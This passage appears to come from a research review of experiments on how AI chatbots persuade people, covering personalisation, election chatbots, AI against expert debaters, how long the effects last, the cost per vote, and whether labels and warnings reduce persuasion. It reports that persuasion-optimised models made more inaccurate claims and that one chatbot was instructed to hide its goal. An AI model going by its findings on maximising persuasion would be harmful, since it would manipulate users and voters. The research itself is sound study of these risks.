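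Accurate personal details can also make a message less persuasive. The 407 British participants in *Personalized to Persuade* read about an invented city planning a flood barrier, and decided whether to approve the risk budget experts recommended. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which gave the same prepared arguments against the experts in every condition. For some participants, the assistant mentioned their work, studies or hobbies and used analogies from them to explain the arguments. For some it was also warm, with greetings, praise and emojis.

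The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either personal analogies or warmth alone weakened the effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. *Personalized to Persuade* suggests several reasons why the analogies weakened the effect, but tested none of them. The personal references may have signalled an attempt to persuade, or the analogies may have diluted the argument with material unrelated to floods. References to someone's hobbies may also seem odd from an otherwise impersonal assistant.

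The 7-point figures are imprecise. With about 100 people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 9.5 points or more, so a smaller effect that reached significance may be overestimated. Participants' decisions showed no such pattern. Whichever assistant they talked to, 54 to 60 per cent of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

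In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied attitudes to genetically modified food in China, where many people distrust it. Their 813 participants, nearly all with some college education, talked with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3. Depending on the condition, the chatbot was given the participant's demographics, their view of the food's risks, both, or neither.

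Xi and colleagues compared three tailored chatbots with one generic chatbot. People became more favourable to the food, and more willing to eat it, in all four conditions. Only the chatbot with both kinds of information did better than the generic one, mainly among people who already took a positive view of the risks. This is weak evidence that a fuller picture of the person helps, though not with the people a campaign would most want to convince. Even if tailoring had no effect, three such comparisons would produce at least one significant difference in roughly one experiment in eight, unless the researchers corrected for this.

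The most intrusive form of tailoring produced the largest apparent benefit. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and held four spoken conversations with a chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo, that argued against their opinions. In two conversations, the headset sent the chatbot their heart rate and pupil size at every turn. The researchers did not tell participants about this until halfway through the session.

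Before participants knew about the signals, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received them and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, participants shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. They moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

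This result does not show that the chatbot read people's feelings. When it received the signals, it was also told to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt to it, instructions it did not otherwise get. About 68 per cent of its replies contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92 per cent when it did not, so participants may just have found replies with fewer questions more convincing. Wei and colleagues could have tested whether the signals themselves mattered by giving the chatbot another person's heart rate with the same instructions, much as Caffier and colleagues showed people posts written for somebody else.

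### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways that could account for their results.

| Experiment | What the tailored version used | Could the untailored version respond to the person? | People per condition | Result of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Yes | About 150 with GPT-4 | 48.7% higher odds of agreement, not significant |
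| Hackenburg and colleagues | Attitude and reasons, in some versions with nine more items | Yes | Thousands | Gain of 0.43 pp |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics and politics | No | About 300 | No detectable gain |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics and religiosity | No | About 650, who saw every kind of post | Gain in one experiment of two |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | Work, studies and hobbies | Yes, with fixed arguments | About 100 | Loss of about 7 points with a neutral tone |
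| Xi and colleagues | Demographics, view of risks, or both | Yes | About 200 | Gain only with both |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Yes | 24, who talked to both versions | Gain of 0.57 points out of 7 |

The choice of comparison explains much of the contrast between the most famous results. The 81.2 per cent figure includes the difference between GPT-4 and a human debater, whereas the 0.43 pp figure compares chatbots with and without personal data. The comparison also matters in other well-known studies. *Personalized to Persuade* points out that every persuasive conversation was personalised in an experiment by Costello and colleagues that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, so nobody can tell what personalisation contributed. It also reports that Lin and colleagues first identified personalisation as the most effective strategy in their election experiments through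 a post hoc analysis, but found no significant difference when they added a group whose conversations were not personalised.

Comparing tailored messages only with wrongly tailored ones can also make tailoring look more effective than it is. In Caffier and colleagues' first experiment, correctly tailored posts did better than wrongly tailored ones but no better than generic ones. Without the generic posts, the experiment might have seemed to show that tailoring works, when only mistaken tailoring made a difference. Meguellati and colleagues' experiment on personality included no generic advertisements. In it, 400 people chose between advertisements tailored to a trait by a language model and by human experts, and they chose the model's 51.1 per cent of the time. Because both sets were tailored, the result doesn't show whether tailoring is worth doing.

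The amount of data about the person explains less. If it were decisive, more data should produce a larger gain. Salvi and colleagues used only six facts and got one of the largest estimates, while Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of less than 1 percentage point even when they combined people's own reasons with nine other items. Hackenburg and Margetts also found no benefit from adding attributes. Only the experiment in China suggests that more data helps.

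The kind of personal data a model has may still affect how persuasive it is. Nobody has tested a chatbot that knows people's personality or moral values on a scale close to that of the British study, so Teeny and Matz's objection has not been answered. The experiments in the table also relied on surveys and sensors, not on what people had told the system in earlier conversations. Everyone who fills in a survey answers the same few questions, but what people mention unprompted may reveal more about what would persuade them.

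A profile may also add little partly because an untailored chatbot soon learns the same things from the user. In the British study, participants could explain their views in their first message, so a chatbot without the profile could have the same information after one turn. If this were the main reason for the small gain, tailoring should help much more in fixed messages, where the system cannot learn from replies. There is little evidence that it does. Neither Argyle and colleagues nor Hackenburg and Margetts found a benefit from tailoring single messages, and Caffier and colleagues found one in only one of their two experiments.

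An experiment could settle this by randomly varying both the profile and the chatbot's freedom to respond. Argyle and colleagues came close to this design, but they did not compare a tailored conversation with an untailored one.

Some disagreement could also arise because a message can seem well suited to someone without changing their mind. This would not explain the difference between the two best-known experiments, since both measured agreement before and after. In the smaller experiments, the conclusion about tailoring could depend on which outcome was measured, though not in a consistent direction. Readers in one experiment rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic charity posts almost equally (4.93 and 4.94), although tailored posts as a whole raised more money. In the flood-barrier experiment, tailoring affected people's stated confidence but had no detectable effect on their decisions.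 In Wei and colleagues' study, ratings of the chatbot dropped in the second half of the session, after participants had learned about the sensors, but their opinions moved about as much as before.

Sample size explains most of the remaining differences between the studies' results. By the calculation given earlier, a trial needs roughly 14,000 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.5 pp, and only the British study comes near that. Small trials of a small benefit should produce a mix of gains, losses and null results, which is roughly what the rest of the table shows.

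The corrected result from Salvi and colleagues fits this explanation. Their simpler analysis put the advantage of GPT-4 with personal facts over human opponents at 0.36 points on the five-point scale, which corresponds to the 81.2 per cent increase in odds. At the same conversion rate, the estimated gain from giving GPT-4 the facts is about 0.24 points, or 6 pp if the scale is stretched to run from 0 to 100, with a confidence interval from about −0.5 to 12 pp. Their experiment was too small to distinguish a negligible benefit from a very large one, and the interval includes a true gain of 0.43 pp, so the two experiments do not contradict each other.

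The British result is therefore the best estimate for a single political conversation that uses survey data. It may not hold for other topics, or for models released since May 2025. *Personalized to Persuade* used a newer model and found no benefit, but it tested only one way of using personal details, with arguments the assistant could not change.

Even a precise average can hide large effects on a few people. If a profile made a chatbot 20 pp more persuasive for 2 per cent of participants and no more persuasive for the rest, the average gain would be 0.4 pp, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Williams and colleagues showed, using simulated therapy users, that a chatbot can learn to single out a minority of that size. Argyle and colleagues compared people with different starting opinions and found that tailoring gave no clear advantage in any group, but they did not look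 for people who were unusually easy to influence. Researchers would have to decide in advance whom to look for, because if they search enough groups after the experiment, some will appear to respond strongly by chance.

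## Comparative experiments: conversation against broadcast and microtargeted messages

A chatbot that knows nothing about a person beforehand can still respond to what the person says. Researchers measure how much this adds to persuasion by comparing conversations to fixed messages. The effects of older political advertising provide a benchmark.

### What advertisements and microtargeting achieved

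Political advertisements usually change minds very little. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found small effects across 59 randomised experiments, whatever the context, message, sender or receiver. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that this was about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, which implies that the average advertisement moved people by about 1 point.

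Effects on election results may be smaller still. *On or off topic?*, a study of targeted advertisements, cites Kalla and Broockman's conclusion that campaign messages have very little influence on results, and sometimes none. By polling day, voters have already heard so many arguments that another one has little effect.

Microtargeting can improve on a broadcast only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose one message moves younger voters by 4 points and older voters by 2, and another does the reverse. If the groups are equally large, broadcasting either message moves people by an average of 3 points, while sending each group its better message moves them by 4. But if the first message works better for both groups, targeting has no advantage over broadcasting it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which new information moved people in much the same way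 whatever their demographics or starting beliefs, which would mean that targeting can add little.

The results of real campaigns are mixed. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* reports that studies of digital campaigns often found no average effect, but that one large field experiment found a campaign had mobilised particular subgroups despite having no effect on average. It also reports that in marketing, targeted campaigns have consistently outperformed broad ones. Argyle and colleagues note that Dobber and co-authors' microtargeting results depended on whether they measured support for a candidate, support for a party, voting intentions or actual votes.

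Salvi and colleagues point out that microtargeting is limited in practice because somebody has to build the profiles and write a message for each target, and because the recipient cannot answer. Language models make the messages easy to write, but recipients can answer only in a conversation.

### The same model with and without a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much conversation adds to persuasion by having some participants in their British study read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 pp with a message and by 2.94 pp more in conversation. GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9 pp with a message and by 3.60 pp more in conversation. The published article gives these gains as 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 figure matches the effects, but 2.94 is 48 per cent of 6.1, so the GPT-4o figure may come from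 a different calculation.

A static message of 200 words, which takes about a minute to read, therefore achieved about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average in the study. The messages also had much larger effects than the 1 point implied for advertisements, but people may be more willing to reconsider a particular policy than a famous candidate.

This comparison does not isolate the value of responding to people, because a conversation also contains more words and facts. Researchers could separate these effects by showing some participants the chatbot's half of somebody else's conversation, which would be as long and contain as many facts but answer another person's objections.

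Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, found that a six-turn argument was not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. The number of turns does not explain the difference, since the British conversations averaged seven, but sample size might. Their experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 pp or more, and all of their persuasive conditions had small effects, of about 2.5 to 4 pp. If conversation increased the effect of a 2.5 pp message by half, as it did in the British study, the gain would be 1.25 pp, which their experiments could easily have missed.

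The content of the conversations probably mattered too. Argyle and colleagues wanted to know whether thinking harder about a message, which psychologists call elaboration, makes people change their minds more, so they kept the core arguments much the same in every condition. The six-turn conversation gave participants more time to think but few new reasons, and the motivational interview gave them no new information. If conversations persuade mainly by supplying more facts, this design removed most of their advantage.

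Their topics, immigration and teachers' political views, were also highly divisive. For the first set of conversations in the British study, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate initial support, so that opinions could move in either direction.

### Three elections

Lin and colleagues tested conversations about candidates, where opinions may be harder to change. According to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot for Harris or Donald Trump in late August and early September 2024. The chatbot tried to increase support for its candidate, encourage that candidate's supporters to vote, and discourage the rival's supporters from voting. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the conversations lasted about six minutes and that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers ran similar experiments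 before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

The table gives the difference in each candidate's share of stated votes between people who talked with that candidate's chatbot and people who talked with the rival's. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots that were allowed to use facts and personalise their messages.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated vote | 95 per cent interval |
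|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 points | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 points | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 points | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points | 2.2 to 10.3 |

Each difference combines the votes that one chatbot won for a candidate with those the other took away. The change from before to after the conversation is smaller, at 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump, 5.0 for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. The American effects are the smallest, perhaps because voters already knew so much about the candidates. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), an earlier version of the article, one referee observed that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics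 and that Trump inspires particularly strong opinions.

Another referee doubted that it matters if someone's support for a candidate falls from 100 points to 98. Some people did change their stated vote, which partly addresses this doubt, though the American analysis of votes was exploratory.

The American chatbots did not detectably discourage anyone from voting. The Trump chatbot raised his supporters' stated chance of voting by 2.6 points, and the Harris chatbot raised her supporters' by 2.4. Neither significantly changed the stated chance among the other candidate's supporters. More than half of Trump's supporters had already put their chance of voting at 100 per cent, which limited how far the average could rise but not how far it could fall.

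In Canada, neither chatbot significantly raised turnout intentions among its candidate's supporters as a whole. Among Carney's supporters who talked with his chatbot, intentions rose by 5.4 points for those who began below 100 per cent and fell by 1.2 points for those who began at 100. Some of this change would probably have happened without a chatbot, because people at the top of a scale can only stay there or move down.

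### What a reply adds

In a conversation, people can say what is holding them back, which the writer of a static message has to guess. Lin and colleagues partly tested how much this matters in the Polish experiment by telling some of the chatbots not to adapt their arguments. These chatbots were not significantly worse at winning votes, but the estimates were imprecise, as the wide intervals in the table suggest, so the experiment could have missed a substantial loss. One result suggested that adaptation helps. Trzaskowski's chatbot raised his supporters' stated chance of voting by 4.4 points when it could personalise, and the effect was 5.2 points smaller when it could not.

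The poor results of deep canvassing in the British study suggest that hearing people out is not enough by itself. There is much stronger evidence that chatbots persuade by supplying facts, and each reply gives them another turn in which to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Across the eight persuasive strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the study's conditions, and 75 per cent among models that companies had trained extensively.

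The most persuasive of the eight instructions was to concentrate on facts. It led the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. When a reward model chose the replies of openly available models, their persuasive effect rose by 2.32 pp, but they made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 pp of that gain. The reward model must also have selected for something else, perhaps better facts or clearer arguments.

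Lin and colleagues tested whether facts mattered by telling some chatbots not to use facts or evidence. In Canada, this reduced Poilievre's gain from 7.2 points to 2.5. The instruction did not significantly weaken the chatbot for Carney or either candidate's chatbot in Poland. Facts therefore clearly mattered in one of the four cases and may have mattered in the others.

### More claims and less accuracy

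Many of the claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81 per cent did. The share of accurate claims tended to fall when they made a model more persuasive.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
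|---|---|---|
| Telling the March 2025 GPT-4o to concentrate on facts | Increased | 62%, against 78% with other instructions |
| Replacing the August 2024 GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.50 pp | Down 12.5 points |
| Letting a reward model choose the replies of openly available models | +2.32 pp | Down 2.2 points |
| Training those models to imitate persuasive conversations | No significant change | Up 4.9 points |

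In the conversations that the researchers' program predicted would be most persuasive, the models made 22.5 claims on average, compared with 5.6 across all conversations. In those most persuasive conversations, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent overall. Newer and larger models were not always more accurate. The share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out more than two years later.

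False claims do not seem to be what makes a chatbot persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote both the British and the election studies, told Science News that it is "not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one large model to make up information, which did not make it significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. More likely, a model that has to produce a great many facts runs out of solid ones and starts adding doubtful ones.

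In the American election experiment, the chatbot arguing for Trump made more inaccurate claims than the one arguing for Harris, according to the peer review file.

### AI against expert humans

Human experts can also listen to objections and answer them, so comparing them with AI shows what AI adds beyond the ability to converse. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The experts could prepare and could win bonuses of £1,000.

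In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy positions by text, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI models, which included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, were instructed to argue with facts.

The AI moved people by an average of 13.9 percentage points (pp) in the first two experiments. In the first, it beat the debaters by 6.0 pp. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. This reduced the gap to 4.1 pp. In the third experiment, the AI beat 19 canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, by 5.9 pp.

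The second experiment also included an AI held to the debaters' speed and message length. Speed was easy to control, but the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new target each day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations finished. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40 per cent of conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words.

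| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 pp |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 pp |
| Debaters without coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 pp |

The restrictions left AI level with the coached debaters. They also reduced the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7.

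The experiment restricted the speed and length of answers together, so it cannot separate their effects. The evidence that making more claims is more persuasive is correlational. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness, and AI had no significant advantage over people after adjusting for the number of claims. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive. But the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, and persuaders who know more facts may be better at arguing in other ways.

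Each extra claim also seems to matter less when there are already many. If the loss of 25 claims explains the whole 4.2 pp drop, each claim accounted for 0.17 pp, compared with 0.30 pp in the earlier British study.

As in that study, people were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

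### Speed or tailoring

The restricted AI could still tailor its answer to each reply, but it lost its lead over the coached debaters. This suggests that AI beats experts by delivering more information in the time available, not by tailoring it better.

Responding to people may still make AI more persuasive. Both the humans and the AI could respond, so comparing them does not isolate this effect. When limited to human speed and length, the AI moved people by roughly 10 pp, writing an estimated 330 words or so over a typical six turns. The 200-word static messages in the earlier British study moved people by 6 to 7 pp, so replying may have an effect beyond the amount of text. But the two studies used different models and issues, which could also explain the gap.

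Making many factual claims could also partly substitute for tailoring. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that a persuader who makes more claims may be more likely to find the argument a person is most receptive to. If, for illustration, each claim had an independent 5 per cent chance of moving a particular person, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one of 12 claims did so, and an 85 per cent chance with 37 claims. A persuader who can make 37 claims therefore needs to know less in advance about which one will work. This might help to explain why personal data added so little in the earlier British study. The researchers could not distinguish this explanation from others, such as people taking a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

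### Raising money for charity

In the fourth experiment, AI competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 followed a strategy from the research on petitions, in which fact-heavy arguments had increased signing the least. It explained what individual donations achieve instead of giving general information about the cause.

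Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. AI persuaded 6.0 percentage points more people to give, and its donors gave more. Its research-based strategy may explain part of this lead. Participants also rated AI higher on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, but people who felt convinced may simply have rated everything highly. The experiment used text and small sums, so the canvassers might do better face to face or when asking for regular donations.

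### How long the effects last

In the earlier British study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained, which is 3 to 4 percentage points if the original effect was about 9. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to the peer review file.

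Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used a longer follow-up, asking 2,782 participants from the first three experiments to rate their attitudes again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 pp to 1.5 pp. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

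These results suggest that most of the effect disappears quickly and the rest fades slowly. At a constant loss of 60 per cent a month, only about 1 per cent of the effect would remain after five months and almost none after ten. The comparison is rough, because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies and models. An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to be only participants being polite to the researchers.

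### The cost of finding people who will talk

Conversations with professional persuaders are expensive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid the canvassers £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation. AI removes most of that cost, but a campaign still has to find people willing to talk.

The published results allow a rough estimate of the cost per vote. In the American experiment, support for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, which is one extra stated vote for every 47 conversations. At £12 an hour, the approximate rate in the expert study, paying someone for a six-minute conversation would cost £1.20, so each extra stated vote would cost about £56. If a third of the effect lasted a month, each vote that lasted that long would cost about £170. These figures exclude the cost of running the model and recruiting participants. A real campaign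 might not pay people to take part, but it would then have to attract them some other way.

People who refuse to talk also reduce the advantage of conversation. GPT-4.5's static message moved readers by 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with it moved people by 10.5. A campaign would do better with conversations only if at least 66 people completed one for every 100 who would have read the message. If the alternative were an advertisement that moved viewers by 1 point, and a conversation moved people by 3.9, about 26 completed conversations for every 100 viewers would be enough. Both calculations assume that people who agree to talk are as easy to persuade as those who refuse.

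That assumption is uncertain. Participants in the earlier British study could leave after two turns and still be paid, yet they stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have found the conversations interesting. But they had already signed up for a paid survey. A referee for the election study suggested that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than others. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI beat human persuaders in 45 of 49 subgroups, but all the participants had chosen to take part.

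They also point out that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A campaign may therefore gain more by reaching ten times as many people than by using a chatbot that is 50% more persuasive.

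## Experiments on resistance: when people argue back and when they give way

People who agree to talk to a chatbot can still resist its message. They usually ignore it, argue against it, doubt its source, or push back because it feels like pressure or intrusion. Psychologists call this last response reactance.

Someone who gets a static message, such as a campaign leaflet, can throw it away, think of objections, distrust the party that printed it or resent being a target, but the party never finds out. A chatbot is harder to ignore because it asks questions, though the person can still leave. People can raise objections with the chatbot and ask who set it up and why, but its instructions may forbid an honest reply. It can soften its tone when someone gets annoyed, but it can also provoke reactance by mentioning personal details.

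Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, give examples of people doubting the source, taken from transcripts of an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. One participant told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another thought it took anything written down as the truth. Both saw a human failing, gullibility, in the chatbot and dismissed its arguments for that reason.

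### Arguing less with a supposed AI

People may argue less when they think the other side is a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to persuade each participant of the opposite view. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to another participant.

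Participants who thought they were talking to an AI expressed disagreement less often. They used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also moved further towards the model's position.

Tomaino's explanation for this is that people strengthen their own views when they argue back, because they have to think of more reasons for them. For example, someone who prefers morning exercise might hear that evening exercise relieves stress, and reply that it is easier to get motivated in the morning. People make this effort partly because changing somebody's mind is satisfying. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people. Many said that an AI could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded, so there seemed little point in arguing with it.

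The researchers tested this explanation in three ways. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued more and the AI's advantage over the supposed human shrank. The same happened when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. When participants instead received a one-way message, the AI lost its advantage. This result counts against the simpler explanation that people find an AI more believable, because a more believable source should have kept its advantage there too.

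The other two tests are less clear-cut. People may think an AI that can change its mind is less sure of its facts, and so trust it less. Telling people to persuade their partner could make them argue with anyone, whatever they believe about AI. Tomaino's account also reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show how much of the AI's influence depended on people's reluctance to argue.

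Other experiments found no such advantage. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people talk to a model that used facts to argue against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Participants' confidence in the belief fell by about the same amount whether the researchers described the model as an AI tool or a human expert. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering or critical advice swayed people just as much when they believed it came from a person.

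Part of this conflict could come from differences in the kind of human the studies compared with AI. Tomaino's participants thought they were talking to someone like themselves, who might well change their own mind about exercise. An expert correcting a false belief may seem as unlikely to change their mind as a machine, and people would then have equally little reason to argue with either. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing an expert with an ordinary person in the same experiment.

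Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) gives a competing explanation of why people might listen to AI. It reports that people saw AI as more objective, and so were more open to opposing political views when the researchers attributed the arguments to AI. This need not contradict Tomaino's result for one-way messages, because people can be open to an argument without being persuaded by it.

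### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults in the week before the rule took effect. Each participant talked for two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was given the fact-heavy prompt that had worked best in the large British study. One group saw no label. A card before the conversation and a banner throughout it told a second group they were talking to an AI. A third group saw the same card with the chatbot's goal and its actual instructions added, including the order to conceal that goal.

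Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with the AI label, but by only 6.3 when people knew the chatbot's goal and instructions. The AI label probably failed to reduce persuasion because it told people nothing new. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30 per cent of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. The result doesn't contradict Tomaino's, because his comparison depended on some participants believing their partner was human.

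People who knew the goal reported more silent arguing, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative. They did not become significantly angrier, and average anger was below 2 out of 7 in every group. Their resistance looks more like counter-arguing than reactance. But participants reported their thoughts after giving their final opinion, so those who had not changed their minds may simply have remembered arguing more.

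A general warning can make people harder to persuade without revealing a particular chatbot's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short notice that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Their two experiments involved 3,208 Americans. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in the first, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the second. Across both, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent (interval 37 to 60). Some participants in the second experiment were also told which side the model would argue, but this made no detectable difference.

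The warnings reduced persuasion only modestly in absolute terms, by 1.8 points out of 100 in the housing experiment and by 3.2 to 3.5 points in the other. Some of the change in the unwarned group may have happened without any persuasion, because the model usually argued against participants' first answers, and extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle. If so, the warnings removed more than half of the real persuasion. They did not significantly lower people's trust in AI generally.

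The exception is an experiment on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An ordinary conversation with GPT-4 lowered that rating by 10.9 points, compared with 9.1 points when the researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The 1.8-point difference could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out that the warning halved the effect, but the researchers put the probability that at least half the effect remained at 97 per cent or more.

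| What people learned | Topic | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Their partner is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | British policies | No detectable change |
| The AI's goal, method and order to conceal the goal (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | British policies | About half as much |
| AI models can be told to persuade and may select their facts (Orchinik and Rand) | American politics | About half as much |
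| The AI will try to change their mind (Costello and colleagues) | Conspiracy theories | No detectable change |

The topic may explain the difference. A political argument can be accurate and still leave out the other side's case, so it matters whether the speaker has a motive for choosing those facts. Evidence that a conspiracy theory is false may convince people whatever the speaker's motive. The warnings also differed. Orchinik and Rand told people to expect selective information, whereas Costello and colleagues told them only about the AI's aim. Knowing the aim does not make people immune in politics either, since the chatbot in the American election experiment influenced participants who knew it would try to persuade them.

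A warning that halves all persuasion may weaken sound arguments as much as misleading ones, so it isn't necessarily an improvement. Neither political experiment shows that warned participants became better at telling sound arguments from misleading ones. The effect may also fade as people get used to the notice. If the warning discloses the chatbot's goal, it depends on whoever deploys the chatbot being honest about that goal.

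Advertising labels may also tell people less than a full explanation would. In one condition of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, shoppers were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw "Sponsored" beside those products throughout. They still found the labels less informative than the debriefing, which described the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI.

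Much less evidence exists on the effect of telling people that a system holds data about them. In the flood-barrier experiment in *Personalized to Persuade*, the assistant said it would explain things in terms of the participant's background, then used personal analogies. The combination made a neutral assistant less persuasive, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of mentioning personal data from that of the analogies. Wei and colleagues told all their participants about the sensors at the same point, after two conversations, so any effect of the news cannot be separated from the effect of those conversations. A cleaner test would give two groups the same personalised chatbot and tell only one group about the stored data.

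### Who resists

Distrust of AI protects people only slightly from being persuaded by it. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments on conspiracy theories, with 2,594 people, and found that each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with 2.1 points more persuasion. Among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the conversations still reduced belief by 10.7 points more than a conversation about something else.

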